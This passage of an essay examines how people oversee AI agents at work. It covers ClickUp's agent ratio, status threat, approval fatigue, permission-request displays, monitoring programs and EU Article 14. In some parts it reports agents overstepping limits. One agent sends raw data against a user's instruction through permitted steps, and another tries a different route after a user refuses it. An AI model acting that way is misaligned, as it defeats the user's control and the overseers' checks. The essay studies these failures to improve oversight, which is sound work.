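Days after Lazzaro's article appeared, ClickUp dismissed 22% of its staff, or about 286 of 1,300 people, according to The Next Web's *ClickUp cuts 22 per cent of staff*. If ClickUp kept all 3,000 agents, the ratio of agents to employees rose to almost exactly three to one. However, Lazzaro's article had already described the ratio as roughly three to one before the layoffs. Tenex's *When Managers Run More Agents Than People You Need Super AI Agents*, an advertisement for an online event with Evans, also gives the ratio as "nearly 3:1".

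The company has since been hiring. Jobmeerkat's *ClickUp* page listed 39 open jobs in mid-November, and ThinkBusiness' *ClickUp opens Dublin EMEA headquarters* reported on 3 December that a new office in Dublin would be the base for nearly 200 staff. Neither figure shows how many people ClickUp employs in total.

The layoffs make it hard to learn much from the ratio. It rose because people left, and anyone who watched 286 colleagues go has reason to worry, whether or not agents outnumber the remaining staff. SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, quotes the recruiter Jan Hendrik von Ahlen on "survivor syndrome", in which those who remain feel anxious, trust the company less, have more work and fear that they will be laid off next. More work leaves less time for checking agents, so worse oversight after the layoffs would also fit the limited-attention explanation.

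### How an agent can lower a person's standing

Status is the esteem and influence people give someone, usually because they think that person is good at something the group needs. A company can't make colleagues admire an employee by giving that employee authority over agents. Status also differs from job security. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) treats loss of status or position as a distinct type of AI threat, in which people worry that roles like theirs will become less valued or less central. Someone can feel this threat even if they are certain they will keep their job.

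Suppose one of five analysts makes the best sales forecasts. Colleagues ask for her advice, and her manager invites her to important meetings. The company then introduces an agent that forecasts as well as she does. Her colleagues can now match her forecasts, so they have less reason to consult her. The manager notices that everyone's forecasts are good and invites her less often. Her forecasts are as good as ever, but she has lost status because status is relative.

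Any of these steps may not happen. Her colleagues may not trust the agent, or the manager may credit her with knowing when the agent is wrong. She can also feel threatened without losing anything, if she expects a loss.

One agent is enough to cause all of this. Eighteen could make it worse if they matched eighteen of her skills, but eighteen copies of the forecasting agent would hardly threaten her more than one would. Who feels threatened should therefore depend much more on what each person is known for and what the agents do well than on the ratio of agents to humans.

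The agent that stands in for Evans is a plausible case. Being able to message the chief executive and get an answer is a common sign of status, and the rule took it away from everyone. Employees whose messages he used to answer presumably lost the most, while a junior employee who would never have dared to write to him may have gained. Again, the change came almost entirely from one of the 3,000 agents.

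### Surveys and imagined meetings

Surveys suggest that people who care about status feel more exposed to AI. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that 40% of white-collar workers worry that AI will replace them in their jobs, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Workers driven by status worry a good deal about their own jobs but less about AI's effects on society. Most of this evidence is about losing a job rather than losing esteem. People who seek status may also feel more exposed simply because they have jobs that AI does well.

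Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, tested the effect of a capable AI system more directly. They showed 50 people videos of a team meeting that included an AI system, and varied how competent the system was and how readily it acted without being asked. Half the study covered how people would see themselves in the meeting, and the other half covered how they would see a colleague. People generally reported more ownership of the work, meaning in the job and satisfaction when the AI system was less competent or less proactive.

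We would expect this from status threat, since an AI system that performs badly leaves more for a person to be good at. But the participants only imagined working with the system, and nobody measured how well they would have checked its output. Feeling less ownership of a result is also not quite the same as fearing a loss of status.

An AI system's initiative may matter separately from its ability. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) argues that unrequested help can backfire. In one of its experiments, people imagined either asking for help or receiving it without asking, from either ChatGPT or a colleague. Including the colleague is a good precaution, because unwanted help from a person can be irritating too.

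### Five ways to protect one's standing

A person who feels this threat might correct the agent's work more than necessary, to show that it needed a human. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found something close to this among 450 remote workers in the United States. They categorised images with AI recommendations and hoped that an evaluator's feedback would get their contracts extended. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and did the task worse.

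The workers did this even though they knew that the evaluator had instructions to judge how accurate they were likely to be. Telling the evaluator about their strong past performance did not remove the effect. Almog found that workers feared that relying heavily on AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgement.

Each worker in this experiment received AI recommendations but did not work with many agents, and the audience that mattered was human. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will sacrifice accuracy to protect their image, but it provides no evidence that being outnumbered causes this.

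Threat improves oversight only if it makes people look harder, not just refuse more. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of them harmful, and an anxious overseer refuses an extra 100 at random. On average, that stops five more harmful actions and 95 useful ones. Some people might well look harder under threat, because catching a serious mistake is a good way to prove their worth. Almog's workers did not, on average, since their accuracy fell.

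Employees can also avoid looking dependent on AI by hiding their use of it. Workers in Almog's study relied on the recommendations more when nobody could see, and employees with the same worry may use agents privately. Hiding an agent almost always weakens oversight, because the agent does not appear on any chart and a colleague who reviews its work may not know to look for the mistakes that agents typically make.

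ClickUp's incentives are the opposite. ClickUp's *Senior Technical Account Manager* (2026), a job advertisement from October, states that the company expects everyone to use AI daily and assesses "AI fluency" when hiring. Employees there have little reason to hide their agents, but they may have some reason to avoid rejecting an agent's work, in case they look bad at using AI. Concern for their image could therefore lead people to refuse too often at one company and too rarely at another, depending on what the boss admires.

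People may also withhold knowledge. Evans and Young both name giving agents enough context as one of ClickUp's biggest challenges. An employee who knows that a certain customer always disputes the first invoice can stay useful by not writing it down. But then only that employee can catch the agent's mistakes with that customer, and nobody can while the employee is on holiday. None of the experiments here measured whether people withhold knowledge, though Julia, the intern at HurumoAI, worried about the company training an AI system on her ideas.

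Claiming credit for an agent's work is less clearly harmful. It hides where the work came from, which makes later checking harder. But someone who puts their own name on a report has a good reason to read it first.

The last response is withdrawal, in which people decide that the contest isn't worth their effort. They may miss meetings or approve whatever the agents produce, which has no obvious benefit for oversight. Withdrawal would look the same as approval fatigue in the logs, so a company would have to ask people why they had stopped checking.

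### When a company calls its AI an employee

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people check work differently when it comes from an "AI employee". The study surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, then gave them five documents with deliberate errors to review and sign off. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. The study attributed the same documents to an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee or a human employee.

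Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference, but it did affect the 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. The levels in the table are derived from the changes the draft paper reports.

| Managers whose organisations list AI agents on a chart | Told an AI tool wrote it | Told an AI employee wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | About 44% | About 37% |
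| Requests for additional review | About 50% | About 72% |

When the managers thought an AI employee had written the documents, they also assigned about nine percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about eight points more to the AI system.

Only about 290 of the surveyed managers were in this group, fewer than a hundred per label, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Organisations that list agents on charts are also more often large and in technology or finance, and their managers are keener on AI, so something other than the chart may explain why those managers reacted. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) gives the fall in errors caught as 18%, while the draft gives 16%. It also attributes the fall to managers in general, which the draft does not support.

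Even so, this is some of the best evidence that how people think of an agent can affect oversight. The documents were the same under every label, so a heavier workload can't explain the difference. The result does not show that being outnumbered by agents matters, because the researchers changed the author's label, not the number of agents.

Status threat is probably not the main cause either. Managers who saw the AI employee as a rival should have been glad to find its mistakes, yet these managers found fewer. Wiles and colleagues think that managers feel they are signing their own work when they approve a tool's draft, but see an employee's draft as somebody else's responsibility. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* gives an example from a participant whose colleagues blamed errors on an AI system named Kevin.

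The extra requests for review might make up for much of the lost care. Suppose managers escalated documents at random, and a second manager caught the same share of the remaining errors as the first. The two stages together would catch about 56% of errors under the tool label and 54% under the employee label. The employee label would also require 22 more reviews for every hundred documents. In practice, the second manager might assume that the first had looked carefully, and then the loss would be larger.

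The label seems to affect how secure managers feel. BCG reports that managers were 13% more likely to be uncertain about their professional identity when their leaders described AI as people. In Wiles and colleagues' survey, these managers were also more worried about job security and had less trust in how the company would use AI, though they were more optimistic about AI. The label may not be the cause, because companies that call their agents employees may also be the ones planning to cut jobs. But MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, says that in the experiment the employee label eroded professional identity and trust, and did not make managers more willing to adopt AI.

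Unlike some of these, ClickUp's chart gives every agent a human owner. That might prevent managers from shifting responsibility to the agent, but the experiment didn't test whether it does.

### Whether managing agents raises a person's status

Evans takes the opposite view of how agents affect people's standing. After the layoffs, he described three kinds of employee that ClickUp needs. "Builders" are engineers and product managers, and he says the best engineers now direct agents instead of writing code. "System managers" automate their own jobs and then own the resulting systems. "Front-liners" spend nearly all their time with customers. ClickUp also introduced salary bands of up to $1 million a year for people who have an enormous impact by creating or managing AI systems.

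On this view, giving an employee thirty agents is a promotion. Microsoft's 2025 survey offers some support from outside ClickUp, since 28% of managers planned to hire someone to manage mixed teams of people and agents. The view also fits the experience of men in nursing, who benefited from being rare because others expected them to lead.

The comparison with ordinary management is weak because agents are much easier to get than human reports. Managing thirty people is impressive partly because people are expensive and few employees get to manage that many. If everyone at ClickUp owns several agents, owning several doesn't set anyone apart, and status has to come from what the agents achieve. Evans seems to agree, since he dismisses companies that celebrate a 500% increase in pull requests as producing volume rather than results.

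The gains may also go to very few people. Five awards a month would reach at most 60 people a year, fewer than 5% of 1,300 employees. Almost five times as many people lost their jobs in the layoffs. Von Ahlen expects only a handful of employees, if any, to earn $1 million, and warns that those who get less will wonder "Why not me?" Evans himself wrote that AI makes the best engineers far more productive, but that everyone else using it slows those engineers down. Agents could raise the status of a few people and lower the status of many others in the same company, which would make both views partly right.

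Higher status does not guarantee better oversight. Evans promises that anyone who automates their own job will always have a job, so a system manager's standing depends on the system appearing to work. This gives managers a reason to find its mistakes before anyone else does, but also an equally strong reason to keep quiet about them. Young could not have hidden Wall-E's false alarm, because it went straight to her colleagues. An owner who finds a subtle error in last month's figures could more easily hide it. ClickUp limits the damage somewhat by not letting agents delete anything or add code to the live product, but an owner can still pass on a wrong number.

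An experiment could separate the effects of threat and pride. Overseers would all check the same agent's work, with the same planted errors. A manager would tell one group that they were competing with the agent, tell a second that they would get credit for its results, and tell a third nothing. The threatened group might reject more good work without catching more errors, as Almog's results suggest. The group with credit at stake might catch as many errors as the others but report fewer, so the researchers would need to record both the errors people caught and the errors they reported.

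## Changes to the workflow that might help

An overseer who misses errors because they are tired needs different help from one who feels alone among machines. Most proposed remedies are for tiredness. Mitchell and colleagues propose many of these, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" by tiring people and eroding their skills.

Training could make this worse if a developer counts approvals as successes when it trains its next model. Tired people approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, so the next model would produce more of them, and people would check them even less. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility but don't show that it has happened.

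They argue for the remedies but do not test them, and they accept that people may dislike tools that slow them down. They recommend using several remedies at once, including some that work even when the overseer is not alert, such as breaks and audits.

### Fewer requests and a reserved list

The most direct remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people for approval less often. A company can list the consequential actions, such as deleting live data or paying out money, that always need a person's approval. Other actions run after an automated check, and people review a sample of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends something similar, with people stepping in according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and less often once agents have proved reliable.

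When agents ask permission for everything, people can end up with less control. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, apparently to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

Suppose two people face 120 requests an hour, 12 of them consequential, and each request takes one person two minutes to read properly. Between them they have 120 minutes, enough for 60 requests, or half.

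| How they use the hour | Consequential requests read, of 12 | Other requests read, of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| They pick requests at random | 6 on average | 54 on average |
| They read the consequential ones first, then a sample | 12 | 48 |
| Both people read every consequential one, then a sample | 12, twice each | 36 |

If the two people read the consequential requests first, they check twice as many of them and six fewer routine ones. The list doesn't have to be perfect. If it missed three of the 12, the two people would read the other nine and have time for 51 of the remaining 111. On average they would still read 10.4 of the 12 consequential requests.

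They should choose the 48 requests at random, so that they can also estimate how many errors are in the requests nobody read. If they find two errors in the 48, they can expect about 2.5 in the other 60. Those 60 have to run with only the automated check, or the backlog will grow by 60 every hour.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

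The rules cut requests from 18 to 10.9 per person, but the group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. People in that group had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, so the rules themselves let little through. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was waiting for an answer.

It's unclear why they approved more when asked less. They did not reliably save time once the time they spent on the rules was counted, so a reserved list may free fewer minutes than the example assumes. The result also suggests using "never" for actions that nobody should approve in a hurry.

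### What a request shows

A shorter queue helps only if people can tell what they are approving. Most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's instruction.

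Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
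| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The best display also took twice as long to use as the short description, so a person could check only half as many requests in the same time. People miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, so overseers at work would probably do worse than these volunteers.

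A monitoring program produces the statement of the combined effect. In a separate test, the program detected 89% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions itself, the success rate of one agent's attacks fell from 43% to 5%. Automatic blocking may therefore help more than a better display when a company can write down what it forbids.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews with software practitioners, suggests showing whether an action can be undone and asking for extra confirmation if it can't. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. A refusal needs to rule out the result the person objected to, or the agent may reach it some other way.

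### A written judgement first

One remedy for deference is to have the overseer write down a judgement before seeing what the agents concluded.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which the model got wrong. People who saw the model's suggestions did much better on the questions it got right but hardly better on those it got wrong, where they adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not. This pattern did not appear when people answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

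People who make their own judgement first are less likely to defer to an AI system if they are sure of that judgement. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered before seeing an AI system's answer. When the two answers differed, those who had been least sure switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those who had been surest. Confident people can be wrong, so their confidence can also lead them to reject a correct answer from the AI.

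Committing to an answer isn't enough. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiments, participants committed to an answer every time and still abandoned most of their right answers when three advisers unanimously disagreed. Having to write down reasons might help, but the experiments did not test that.

Writing takes time. If it adds a minute to each of the 12 consequential requests in the example, those requests take 36 minutes instead of 24, and the two people can sample 42 others instead of 48. An overseer also can't judge a large change to a program independently without redoing much of the work, but they can first answer a narrower question, such as what access the task should need, and then check whether the agent has asked for more.

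### A second overseer

A second person can provide company, share the reading or catch what the first person missed. The argument for company is based on Sachdeva's finding that people need at least one other person on the team, and on Asch's finding that a single ally greatly reduces conformity. Neither finding comes from research on people who supervise agents.

To catch more errors, both people have to read the same request. If each independently catches 70% of errors, together they catch 91%. If each catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, together they catch about 25%. Both combined figures are too high, because errors that are hard for one person to see are usually hard for the other too.

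The second person should decide before learning what the first decided. Otherwise, they may defer to a colleague instead of an agent. Each may also read less carefully, expecting the other to catch any mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues add that an overseer should not benefit from approval. On that principle, the person who owns an agent at a company like ClickUp shouldn't be the only one to approve its work.

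### One visible agent in front of many

Having one agent communicate with the person on behalf of the others cuts the number of messages the person receives. Sachdeva suggests this because it might also make the person feel less outnumbered.

Putting one agent in charge of the others might help, but only if that agent can coordinate them. In *Understanding Human–Multi-Agent Team Formation for Creative Work* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 12 professional designers built teams of agents to come up with ideas, and rebuilt them twice after seeing how they worked. Many designers began by putting an agent in charge. These lead agents gave feedback but made no decisions, and one designer felt the discussion was "going in circles". Most designers ended up directing all the agents themselves.

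Agents were also poor at sorting good ideas from bad. They gave nearly every idea a similar high score, while the designers' scores were lower and varied much more. A front agent that scored ideas this way would pass nearly all of them on.

Agents may coordinate better when they can check their results, as in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, than when they are inventing products, which has no right answer. A front agent, which speaks to people on behalf of the other agents, can hide disagreement among them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) favours showing people several AI personas for a related reason, to avoid presenting a single definitive answer.

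A compromise is to have the front agent report any objection in the objecting agent's own words. That gives people some extra reading, but much less than following every agent would.

### A dissenting agent

A company can instruct one agent to argue against the others, so that the overseer hears an objection before agreeing. This is meant to reduce the overseer's deference to the agents, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, a dissenting adviser helped people keep their wrong answers about as much as their right ones.

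Dissent may be more useful as a warning. When panels of three gave unanimous advice, people's confidence rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, and when the advice was split, it fell by about 0.2. An overseer who feels less sure has a reason to investigate, if there is time.

Lee and Lee propose showing whether agents share the same memory or sources, and preventing agents from changing their answers just because other agents have. They would also add a pause for reflection when the agents agree unusually fast. They warn that such friction adds to people's workload, and say it should be greatest where the stakes are high.

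A Korean experiment tested whether AI could help people who disagree with a more powerful majority. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe choice and the junior a bold one, and the junior believed the seniors would decide on a bonus.

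Every group made two decisions, one without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI system argued against the majority. In the rest, it also let the junior send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The table gives the juniors' average ratings out of seven.

| | No AI | AI argued against the majority | AI also passed on the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
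| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Liked the overall process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The juniors were happier when the AI made its own arguments, because they were no longer the only ones to disagree. Having the AI pass on their views anonymously was supposed to protect them, but it made things worse. The seniors discounted the messages because they came from a machine. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), Lee and Lee explain that the juniors became invisible in two ways, since nobody knew the views were theirs and nobody took the views seriously.

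About 80% of the decisions still matched what the seniors wanted. Only 12 juniors used each system, so the size of the effects is uncertain. An overseer also has more power over agents than these juniors had over their seniors, so the experiment best fits an overseer who has to persuade managers that the agents are wrong. It suggests that the overseer should object in person, and that a dissenting agent may make objecting more comfortable without changing the outcome.

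### A voting rule that protects a minority

The political scientists Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg found that the way a group makes decisions can matter as much as its make-up. *Gender and Women's Influence in Public Settings* (Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Mattioli, 2015) describes an experiment in which people in two American towns discussed poverty and income redistribution. The researchers varied the share of women in each group from 20% to 80%, and told some groups to decide by majority vote and others to decide unanimously.

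Under majority rule, women in the minority spoke less than their share of the group, and other members were less likely to see them as influential. They had more influence in groups with more women, but in many cases they spoke in proportion to their numbers only once they were a large majority. When decisions had to be unanimous, women spoke at close to the men's average rate even when there were very few of them. Adding more women under this rule brought no clear further gain, and their share of speaking time fell.

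The same proportions had different effects under different decision rules, which is a problem for any forecast based on proportions alone, including Kanter's. Mendelberg and colleagues think people take majority rule as a sign that they are in a contest and can ignore the minority, and unanimity as a sign that everyone's agreement matters. Agents may not interpret the rules this way, so any benefit to overseers would have to come from the veto that unanimity gives them.

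When a company lets reviewing agents approve work by majority, two people lose to eighteen agents whenever the agents agree. The company could instead require a person's consent for everything on the reserved list, however many agents are in favour. This rule matters less where an overseer can already refuse any action. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had the final say and still deferred, so people with a veto also need time to use it.

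Letting any single agent block an action would also protect minorities among the agents, but more safe actions would be blocked. If five reviewing agents each wrongly object to 2% of safe actions, independently of one another, together they will block 9.6% of them.

### Planted errors and rotation

A company usually can't tell from its logs whether overseers are reading carefully. It can test this by planting known errors among the requests, safeguarded so that none can do damage, and then tell people which ones they missed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed error as the cue for a break, a change of task or retraining.

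Planted errors may also improve attention by making problems less rare. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they received feedback. They also raised more false alarms, so a company should expect overseers to refuse more good work.

A few planted errors aren't enough to measure how reliably one person catches errors. If an overseer faces two a day for 20 working days and catches 28 of the 40, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 85%. The planted errors also have to vary, or people will learn to recognise them.

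Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may start using the scores to judge performance. For two people among eighteen agents, that would create the performance pressure Kanter described. Giving the scores only to the overseers would reduce the pressure, but the company would learn less.

Rotation deals with fatigue and fading skills. People can move between tasks, take turns at overseeing, or sometimes do the work without agents. In a 1996 flight simulation study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Mustapha Mouloua, people who took back an automated monitoring task for ten minutes spotted more of the automation's failures once it was running again.

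If the two overseers in the example each spent one hour in eight doing the agents' work by hand, they could read an average of 52.5 requests an hour instead of 60. Handing over to someone else also loses context, because the newcomer doesn't know what the agents did that morning. Rotation would not have solved the problem for Anthropic's testers, who missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session.

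### A cap on agents per person

The management scholar Thomas Davenport has suggested that each person should supervise fewer than ten agents. A cap is easy to understand and enforce, and it could help with overload and the feeling of being outnumbered.

However, the number of agents is a poor measure of the work they create. Two people with eighteen agents have nine each, which is within Davenport's limit. If each agent makes a request about every nine minutes, the two people receive 120 requests an hour. At two minutes per request, they can read only half of them. To read them all, they could have no more than nine agents between them. One of Lim and colleagues' designers struggled to keep up with just three agents, because each request for feedback meant going back over that agent's earlier work.

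The number of agents one person can supervise, like the fan-out of robots, depends on how often each agent needs help and for how long. A company could cap the minutes of review that each person's agents require in an hour, and pause new work when the total reaches the cap. Companies would resist this, presumably because it reduces output. It also relies on an honest estimate of how long a proper review takes, because overseers who barely look at the work will seem to have time to spare.

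### What EU law requires

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that even a diligent user can't oversee a system well without knowing what it can and can't do, seeing what it is doing, being able to control it and having time to step in. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share responsibility for this.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the context and how independently the system acts. The overseer must be able to:

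- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate.

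Article 14 doesn't limit how many agents a person may oversee or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The two people with 120 requests an hour could have all the powers it lists and still leave half the requests unread, although a regulator might then doubt that the oversight was effective.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, including biometric identification and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Ordinary programming agents are generally not high-risk under the Act, so companies that use them will mostly decide for themselves which of these remedies to adopt.
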